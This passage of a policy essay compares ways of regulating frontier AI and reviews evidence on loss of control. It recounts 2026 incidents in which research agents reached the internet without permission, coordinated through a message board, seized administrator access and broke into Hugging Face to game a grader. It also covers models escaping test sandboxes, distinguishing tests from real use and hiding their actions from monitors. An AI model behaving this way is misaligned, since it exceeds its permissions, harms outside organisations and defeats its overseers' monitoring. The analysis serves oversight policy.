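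Their sample rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. Such a company might have to report at regular intervals any dangerous new capability it had found in a model it was "training, storing, or deploying", and to report major decisions between those dates. Neither duty requires anyone to define when an updated model becomes a new one. Supervisors could also investigate dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as a poorly guarded research secret, a saboteur on the staff, or a company quietly abolishing its safety committee.

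One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the split would be easy to notice. They admit that they have no very good answer for small companies that eventually match today's dangerous capabilities on a modest budget.

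Banking also shows that regulators with access to a company do not always act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 even though Federal Reserve examiners had found serious weaknesses in how it managed risk. Bank examiners also have agreed-upon measures, such as the ratio of capital to loans, but nobody has yet devised an equivalent for the risk that a company will lose control of its AI models.

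### Private certifiers, liability and insurance

Some writers doubt that a government agency could keep up with AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a public commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort when customers misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

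Developers might favour the most lenient certifier. To deter this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every company certified by that certifier loses its protection at once. A careful developer would therefore avoid sharing a certifier with careless ones. But a commission might hesitate to impose so broad a penalty, particularly if most of the industry had chosen the same certifier.

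The bargain is also poorly suited to preventing loss of control. Ball would keep developers fully liable for their own use of a model, including when the model escapes during internal use and harms outsiders. That is sensible, but certification then gives developers no legal reward for preventing such an escape. A certifier could still insist on precautions, but a company that disliked them could stay out of the scheme.

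Anthropic says that complying with regulation should give a developer no immunity from liability and no presumption in its favour. A company that passed every required test could then still be sued, so it would have a reason to look for risks the agency had not listed. This incentive is the main thing liability adds to advance regulation. Liability has its own limits, especially when the harm exceeds what a company can pay.

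Compulsory insurance would turn some of that later liability into a check beforehand. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can inspect a developer, charge more for risky practices or refuse to cover it. US law has required nuclear reactor owners to have financial cover since 1957. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has no record of catastrophes. Ball recalls that in the 1980s unpredictable lawsuits left vaccine makers, aircraft makers and even day-care providers unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get any. If AI developers needed insurance to operate, a similar retreat by insurers could shut them down without any public decision or right of appeal.

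### Whether this reaches training and internal use

Approval at release still comes too late to prevent damage done during training or internal use. The thalidomide trials exposed the same gap in drug law, and Congress closed it by extending the FDA's authority back to the first human dose. AI law could similarly give a regulator authority from a model's first serious internal use.

The comparison is weaker for training. A new drug cannot harm patients until someone takes it, but a model may be able to act during training, especially if the developer has given it software tools or internet access. The FDA also has animal data before the first human trial, whereas nobody can test a model before its training begins. As partial substitutes, Anderljung and colleagues suggest predicting dangerous capabilities from the results of earlier models and testing copies saved partway through training.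 Beyond that, a regulator can only judge the developer, by asking how well it guards its computers, what result would make it stop the training run, and who has the authority to stop it.

Those questions are about a company, so supervising the whole company is the best answer to the timing objection. An examiner can start work before a model is finished or a release date is set. But an examiner who can only read reports may be unable to stop a dangerous training run. The Anthropic framework has this weakness. Its risk reports would cover models in internal use if they were substantially riskier than the released ones, but its remedies are fines for deploying unsafe models, bans on further deployment and limits on models already deployed, none of which would stop a training run. The framework elsewhere refers to deploying models internally, so an agency could argue that a ban extends to internal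 use.

Lawmakers could give a supervisor the power to halt training, though US states have shown little interest in doing so. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. A supervisor with that power would be controlling AI development, whatever the statute called it. The defenders of ordinary regulation are right that it can act before harm occurs and can cover a company's internal operations. They still have to decide whether a public authority should be able to stop a company from building a model, and the examples of drugs, aircraft and banks do not settle that question for AI.

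### The agency this would require

An agency with all these functions would have few companies to oversee. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, whereas the FDA's drug centre, with more than 2,200 employees in 2006, oversaw about 11,000 drugs. Hiring would be harder, because AI companies want the same people. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators who know less than the industry tend to serve its interests, and suggest waiting periods before officials can take jobs with companies they regulated.

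Fees could pay for the staff. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA for reviews, and Meadows reports that the fees allowed the agency to increase its review staff by 60%. In return, the agency committed to deadlines. Fees make an agency partly dependent on the companies it judges, and outside evaluators would have the same problem if developers chose and paid them. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random.

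The tests are less ready than the institutional structures. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to know which dangerous capabilities a model has and how reliably it does what people intend, and they expected reliability to be harder to measure. Drug reviewers can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, but no comparable trial exists for loss of control. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

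A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen when a government acts without an agreed standard. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) from the consultancy FGS Global reports that the US government objected to a flaw in Claude Fable 5 that let users get around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Late that month the models were still offline, and the two sides were trying to agree on how to evaluate such flaws in future.

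The agency would need powers to demand information, enter sites, order a pause, refuse approval and withdraw it later. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a developer may proceed if the agency does not respond. Under current drug law, a trial may start if the regulator does not object within 30 days, but a drug cannot be sold without explicit approval. An AI law could likewise let training runs begin after a short notice period and require explicit approval for release, and perhaps for giving a model wide permissions inside the company.

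Appeals involve a choice between letting a regulator act quickly and restraining it. The FDA can impose a clinical hold by telephone. It then has 30 days to explain its reasons in writing, and another 30 to review the company's response, while the hold stays in force. Under one option in the Anthropic framework, the AI regulator would have to win a lawsuit before it could impose anything except provisional measures when a catastrophe was imminent. This would protect developers from officials who want to punish a company for its politics, a danger Amodei also raises. But it would put the burden of proof back on the government, and a lawsuit is a slow way to deal with a model that may already be misbehaving inside the company. An immediate hold, with a court hearing within days, would reduce both dangers, though a developer that won would still have lost time to its competitors.

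## The case for regulating uses and leaving development free

Even if a government can stop a training run, it may be wiser not to. Some opponents of development control expect other countries to keep building whatever one country forbids. Others fear that development licences would give too much power to the few companies that held them. Both groups would instead regulate what people do with AI, and most would also prepare society for the failures that such rules do not prevent.

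### Why restraint might not last

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks lawmakers confuse the use of AI with its development. Writing in June 2026 for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, he accepts the rules governments already apply to AI in hiring, lending and medicine, but thinks they make control of development look more feasible than it is. Dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions pursue frontier AI, and he doubts that inspectors could verify what they are doing.

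Even if inspectors could verify compliance, Koonin expects states to keep an agreement only while it requires little sacrifice. His main example is climate policy. The costs of cutting emissions are immediate and fall on identifiable groups, while the benefits are distant and shared with countries that do nothing, so governments have repeatedly missed or abandoned their targets. An AI agreement would be harder to sustain because AI also brings military power. A country that accepts limits while its rival ignores them loses security as well as income, and the temptation to cheat grows as AI matters more in war. Democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional, so the agreement would restrain the countries that worry Koonin least.

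Koonin also thinks voters would turn against limits on AI. Few people lost anything when their government gave up nuclear weapons, but limits on AI could deprive them of better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields. Doctors, farmers and software developers would have reason to object. He acknowledges that many Americans already dislike AI, but says they overwhelmingly object to how people use it and to its energy needs, not to American leadership in developing it.

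That last claim already looks dated. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, reported that warnings of existential risk had reached the broader public, along with calls to slow development. Ben Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks some proposals to restrict AI companies could become litmus tests in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary. Neither observation shows that restraint would survive for decades. But many of the benefits Koonin lists come from models that already exist, and a limit on new training runs would not take diagnostic software away from hospitals. Patients would lose the improvements that later models might have brought, but it would be hard to organise a lobby around that loss.

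The argument from self-interest is stronger. Still, Koonin grants that non-proliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and supporters of pacing ask only for delay. He calls rules that slow only Western companies "strategic abdication". That is fair if a careless rival is close behind, but less fair if the danger is a system that nobody can control, since a government then has a selfish reason not to build one. When Koonin discusses incentives, he treats advanced AI almost entirely as an advantage to its owner. He notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, another Hoover author, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry and recommends a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

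### What Koonin would do instead

Koonin wants to shape development without trying to prevent it. Under his proposal, frontier developers in the United States would keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and a designated government body could read them in confidence. He prefers this to requiring approval before release, which he thinks is poorly suited to models with so many uses. He would also spend public money on protecting infrastructure, detecting hostile AI systems and guarding model weights against theft.

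In this scheme, American leadership is a goal in itself. If somebody is going to build the most capable systems, Koonin wants it to be companies that face courts, journalists and elections.

He would limit international agreements to a few uses that have little legitimate value, such as AI for designing biological weapons or attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons. He bases this on DNA synthesis screening, in which companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Almost nobody has a good reason to order those sequences, so a ban blocks little legitimate work and governments have less reason to cheat.

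Finally, Koonin wants public funding for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Companies underinvest in this research because everyone shares the benefits. He expects progress in it to make later oversight easier, so he does not think the present limits on regulation are permanent.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

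Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend similar policies without Koonin's emphasis on national power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factories first had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to transform society at a similar pace. They think its benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of research matters less than the speed of adoption. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that this argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

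Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing weights. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect enforcement to become steadily harsher. They also think it would be dangerous for these policies to succeed. If thousands of products depend on a few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

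Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep working. Like other advance measures, it requires action before harm occurs, but the action protects whatever the AI might damage. In phishing, for example, criminals send emails to trick people into revealing passwords. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing credentials, so training a model to refuse will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message.

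Kapoor and Narayanan updated the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new capabilities may justify keeping some products off the market. Software for finding security flaws has outperformed unaided humans for years, they argue, and defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. They also say openly available models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay access by at most that long. They concede that even a short delay could be useful, and that voluntary testing before release might give defenders time to prepare.

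The few-months argument is persuasive about misuse, because criminals can wait for the next free model, but less so about a developer losing control of its own system. That second risk depends on when anyone first builds such a system, and slowing the leaders postpones that date unless the followers overtake them.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison with electricity because a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Yet it finds that the policy conclusions may be correct, because if AI is abnormally powerful, it matters even more that defenders keep up with attackers and that the West keeps control of its direction. This is close to Koonin's position.

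### Licences and the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had already made a more radical case against licensing. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard 2023) reviewed the licensing proposal of Anderljung and colleagues, then opposed any attempt to make models safe during development.

Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its owner won't use it to do harm. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow access only through a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But the company's own staff still have the full model. They can adapt it to new tasks, study its weights and use it to build a better one, which increases their lead. Licensing was unnecessary if AI turns out to be only moderately important,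 and if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will have put it in the hands of a few companies and anyone who can steal it from them. Howard would rather make powerful models open, so that many more people can find flaws and build defences.

Howard is right that safety rules can entrench the companies that can afford to follow them. But the cost of training already keeps most people out, even without a licensing requirement. His warning about theft also supports some regulation of developers, because if model weights are valuable enough to steal, developers should have a legal duty to guard them. Openness is also harder to reverse than a bad licensing law, which a legislature can repeal.

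Howard also wrote in 2023 that "we have time", citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. Few people would rely on that estimate now. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect society to change slowly, but they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

### The institutions this view needs

A government can leave development free and still regulate extensively. In *Rules for Robots*, an earlier case for regulating AI by application, Broughel borrows a distinction between technologies that are "born captive", in fields that agencies already oversee, and those that are "born free". A diagnostic tool is born captive, so a medical regulator can deal with it, but a new kind of online assistant may have no regulator until something goes wrong.

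Sector regulators can act firmly where they exist. Narayanan and Kapoor give them part of the credit for the improvement in self-driving cars. Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, financial regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. The rule came after the crash, but the market had recovered enough to benefit from it.

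Courts would deal with much of the rest. Howard would generally hold the person who misuses a model responsible, rather than the company that made it. In a 2024 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Howard warned that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools. However, Lorica points out that it can be hard to tell a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it.

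Sometimes the responsible company is hard to identify. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). OpenAI later identified its own models as the source, and existing authorities then opened inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. But an authority cannot investigate a company it has not identified, so this approach depends on honest reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor want compulsory reports of harmful events and legal protection for whistleblowers, because the public AI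 Incident Database relies on news stories and misses events that journalists don't cover.

The largest expense would be defence. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, along with rewards for people who report flaws. Private donors may cover some of this. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans to help organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves. But most of it requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at all of these. They suspect this is why restrictions on a few companies look attractive. The government's failings are also the main practical weakness of their own proposal, because the defences will not protect anyone unless they are funded. In November 2026 they and Bommasani were still calling resilience the most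 neglected part of managing AI risk.

### Failures too large to recover from

Resilience depends on people surviving with enough of their institutions intact to recover. It suits the failures that Stix and colleagues call deviation, and well-prepared societies might get through a bounded loss of control, but resilience is no help after a strict loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm against its developer's intentions, is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements ruled out an impact. The comparison is useful, but it does not favour waiting, because astronomers could track the asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas developers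 learn about more capable models largely by building them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has proved itself on minor ones. A robot that steals paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly will not be put in charge of a factory. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a system with no common sense acquires enormous power. The argument is weaker against a system that behaves well only while it is being watched, a problem they call "a mere engineering problem". It is also weaker if a model gains access to outside computers during a test, before anyone has decided to trust it with anything.

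Their best answer is that many defences work against every kind of attacker. For example, securing a hospital's network makes it harder for both criminals and an escaped AI to break in. They also object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of risk estimates that vary by orders of magnitude and that reasonable people reject. This objection is serious for a permanent ban, but less serious for a temporary order based on what an inspector has found in a particular model.

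Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, including open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But if a government changes course only after a dangerous model has been released, it is too late to control that model.

### Rules on use that reach inside developers

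Howard assumes that a model is only a mathematical function, so developing one cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to a research model available only inside the company. Howard could reply that running a model in a test is a use. But then regulating use would include regulating what developers do internally before release, which would leave little of the freedom to develop models that he wanted to protect.

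Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering enforcement. They want investigators to examine how OpenAI's managers designed the environment in which the models ran, because blaming "rogue" agents would give the company a ready-made defence. The managers' design choices were decisions about development, even though the inquiries came after the harm.

Koonin's transparency duties go further, because he would give supervisors "the ability to require mitigations before problems become public crises". Suppose a supervisor tells a developer to fix a model before using it to train the next one, and the developer refuses. If the supervisor can stop the work, Koonin has accepted a form of development control; otherwise the requirement is only advice. He also criticises bank-style supervision because an AI company could move abroad to escape it, but a company could escape his disclosure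 rules the same way. He answers that governments should claim only to supervise companies within their borders. This is reasonable, but supporters of a domestic power to halt training can give the same answer.

Other sceptics have moved in this direction. Lorica prefers to rely on existing law for particular industries, but he supports security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and access for independent evaluators. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan called full recursive self-improvement, with no people left in the process, "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than a compute threshold. He thinks people stay in control because human judgement is a bottleneck in research, and he expects it to remain one even when AI can do every well-defined research task. He does not think full recursive self-improvement is close. Early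 tests support him to some extent. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research.

Lorica is less sure that a ban on AI self-improvement is workable. He asks whether it would cover a coding agent that speeds up a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result. Developers already use AI for this kind of work, so a broad definition would prohibit ordinary engineering, while a narrow one might let a company avoid the ban by having a single employee approve whatever the AI proposes.

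## What is known about loss of control during development

Whether governments can safely wait for AI failures before acting depends partly on whether people can notice and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will do so in most cases, while supporters of development control fear a failure that nobody could undo. Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence of loss of control came from experiments. There are now also several small, real cases in which AI models attacked outsiders' systems during testing.

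### Gradual or sudden, temporary or permanent

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe two routes to loss of control. In the first, an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) escapes from the computers it runs on and acquires resources for itself. In the second, an organisation gives an agent legitimate work, the staff find it useful and check it less, and eventually it makes decisions that nobody meant to hand over. An early sign of trouble on this second route came in December 2025, when an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues think the second route is the nearer danger because today's AI already has the abilities it requires.

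A gradual loss of control can be harder to reverse than a sudden one. Engineers might catch an escaped agent within a day, but a company that has relied on AI for ten years may no longer employ anyone who could do the work without it.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed a scale of failures that runs from deviation through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. It classifies a failure by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt), but not by its speed.

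The scale has no name for a failure that does little damage but that nobody can end, such as an AI that has copied itself onto computers around the world but has so far done nothing with them. Anyone who looked only at the damage would class this as a deviation, even though the best opportunity to prevent something worse would already have passed.

If failures move up this scale one step at a time, people can hope to learn from each step. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* is less hopeful. The organisation, which gives career advice and ranks global problems, thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years and might permanently disempower humanity. It agrees that the incidents so far have done no significant damage.

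### The OpenAI agents

In a paper published on 23 June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed a real incident. Agents at OpenAI had first reached the internet without permission four weeks earlier.

OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever earns a high score. The models worked as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and many were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the necessary files were online. On 12 May, one agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note, and agents began using the service as a message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical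 report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time an OpenAI team saw the forbidden access and some message-board activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | A security alert went off; staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue |
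| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI reports no response at this point |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents and, a day later, to their link with Hugging Face |

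OpenAI took almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access to understand what was happening. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. On 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert two days later was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, not about Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection when OpenAI found stolen credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have identified the source without OpenAI's help.

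The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data. They also used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and someone's account at a third company. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected.

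This was a deviation in terms of damage, but its persistence is harder to judge. OpenAI's first clean-up removed the message board, but the agents had another one working within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how, on 19 July, a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to obtain administrator access again. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it shut down most of the models within days, but found one more version from the same family on 29 July.

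The behaviour developed over two months, but at Hugging Face the agents went from running code in one isolated part of a server to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours. The weekly council that the Oman Observer article proposed could not have stopped the break-in, but it could have met seven or eight times between the first sighting and the discovery.

### Why OpenAI missed it

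OpenAI already had software that monitors the reasoning its models write down as they work, but it was not running this software on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though this slightly overstates what the monitors it had in July could do. The models inside the company also had weaker safeguards than the ones sold to customers. OpenAI found that with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold.

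The cause was partly in the training, so better security would not have removed it. During one run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and training rewarded them for it. Most of the agents at the centre of the incident already had the answer to their test question but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader would require more. One noted that harming real infrastructure was out of bounds and paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part.

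This strengthens the case for supervising training as well as internal use. A half-trained model that only produces text has few ways of acting on the world. But these models had software tools during training, and agents reached the internet in May, while training runs were still going on.

OpenAI's account has had limited outside scrutiny. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety research group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also notes that METR had not agreed to look for every root cause. Public knowledge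 of the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's transcripts and the limits of testing

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, that it had not known about. In these incidents, Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and broken into the live systems of real organisations.

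Four in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000, but this rate does not measure how dangerous the models are, because some of the transcripts come from tests that gave the model no route out of its sandbox. The more useful finding is about detection, since Anthropic already had records of the break-ins in its own files.

The written reasoning of the OpenAI agents suggests that a model might carry out an attack even if it gives the right answer when a test asks about one. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but weighed those doubts against the goal of finding a solution. The agent that carried on after a "GO" had also recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure.

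The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had warned in February that models were telling tests from real use and increasingly exploiting loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore release a model without discovering a dangerous ability.

### The UN panel and its critics

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts. The panel published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI case, in September 2026. The brief's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings of one route to loss of control. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, argued that three conditions had coincided: a goal that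 conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI had arguably lost control for several weeks by that definition, but not by the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it could regain control once it knew there was a problem.

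The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It adds that this uncertainty is no reason to assume AI will stay controllable, and that stopping these agents does not prove anyone could stop more capable ones. It draws the immediate lesson that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

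*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel has turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that calling agents "rogue" treats software as a person and hides more important issues. Plenty of evidence supports this view. OpenAI left its monitors off, and its staff let the June test continue.

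On both readings, the fault arose during development, because OpenAI chose the training tasks and rewards as well as the security measures, but the remedies differ. If weak security was the whole problem, ordinary security rules for developers would largely solve it. If training tends to produce agents that cheat and hide it, stronger sandboxes would still help, but they would have to keep improving as fast as the agents.

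### What the experiments support

Before these cases, the evidence on loss of control consisted largely of laboratory studies. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 of them in October. They first listed eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Then three people independently rated each study on three questions, and a majority vote settled their disagreements:

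- Does the study measure what it claims to measure? A model that appears to deceive may only be repeating a pattern from its training data.
- Does it cover the whole of the property or just one corner of it?
- Would the result hold outside the laboratory?

A study that failed on any question counted as "speculative". If a study received mostly cautions, the property counted as "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on the results. If it received mostly good marks, the property counted as "highly" plausible or implausible.

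Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible: strategic deception, reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way), agency, self-preservation, persuasion, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal in training and pursues it in new situations. The evidence on models copying themselves was speculative, because the only two studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. No property was rated highly plausible or highly implausible.

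These labels grade the evidence, not the risk. "Weakly plausible" means some evidence exists but has serious flaws. The verdict is still a useful check on confident claims, particularly because Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They found the evidence weak even though they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured alarming results.

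However, the review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and the incidents of 2026 provide some of the evidence it found missing. No study did well on the third question, about behavior outside the laboratory, and Uuk and colleagues considered it unconfirmed that reward hacking would emerge in natural conditions. OpenAI's agents later broke into a real company to cheat on a test. The review's conclusion about situational awareness may also be out of date, since models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The incidents provide much less evidence about self-preservation or copying. OpenAI describes agents that kept a foothold in its systems, but none that copied its own weights or resisted being switched off.

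Those properties matter most for a permanent loss of control, and researchers may never be able to study them realistically. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would require letting it try. Uuk and colleagues therefore expect the evidence on the most dangerous abilities to stay weak, whether or not models have them. They also did not examine how the properties might combine, or what happens when people hand over decisions to AI until oversight stops working, which is the route to loss of control that Bollinger and colleagues worry about most.

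### What small failures can teach

People who favour learning from incidents can find support in these cases. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also held back some training while it strengthened security. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Hugging Face reported an intruder before OpenAI knew it had a problem. Kapoor and Narayanan would hope for this from well-defended organisations.

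People learn little from small failures if they treat them as ordinary computer problems. OpenAI had a sighting in May, an alert in June and an outage in early July. Its July repair closed a security hole but did not change the models. Serious learning started only after another company had been harmed.

The known failures are also a biased sample, because they are the ones people detected. OpenAI's agents scanned a network, crashed a service and made unusual requests, each of which set off an alarm. An agent that worked quietly might have set off none, so the fact that people contained every known failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories have moved quickly to lock down their systems since the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind what the models can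 do.

None of this establishes that a permanent loss of control is coming. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these did, and a truly rogue one that has left its servers and is evading human control. Nobody has reported a truly rogue AI. The size of the gap between the two is a matter of judgement, and the incidents cannot settle it because the models may have lacked either the ability to go further or any reason to.

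OpenAI never planned to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a safety test before release would not have applied to it. A duty to report incidents could have applied, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised in May that there was an incident to report.

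## What present law reaches inside an AI company

The EU's AI Act and the state laws in California and New York impose duties on AI companies before any harm occurs, including risk assessments, published safety plans and notices to officials. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it trains a frontier model. The complaint that existing AI law only reacts to harm is therefore at least partly wrong. How wrong it is depends on whether each law covers training, internal use, release or harm, and on whether an official can stop any of these.

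### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans the sale or use of AI systems that manipulate people into harming themselves, score citizens on their social behaviour, or, except for medical or safety reasons, infer the emotions of workers or pupils. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that these bans do not restrict development, because a company may still build a system that it may not sell or use. It adds that enforcement starts only after someone has deployed the system and the harm has become measurable.

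The lawyer is right about development but overstates the point about enforcement. Selling or using a banned system is itself the offence, so an employer who installs emotion-reading cameras breaks the law on the first day, even if the cameras have hurt no one. The EU AI Act also treats a company's own use of a system in the EU as putting it into service, so keeping a banned system in-house is no defence.

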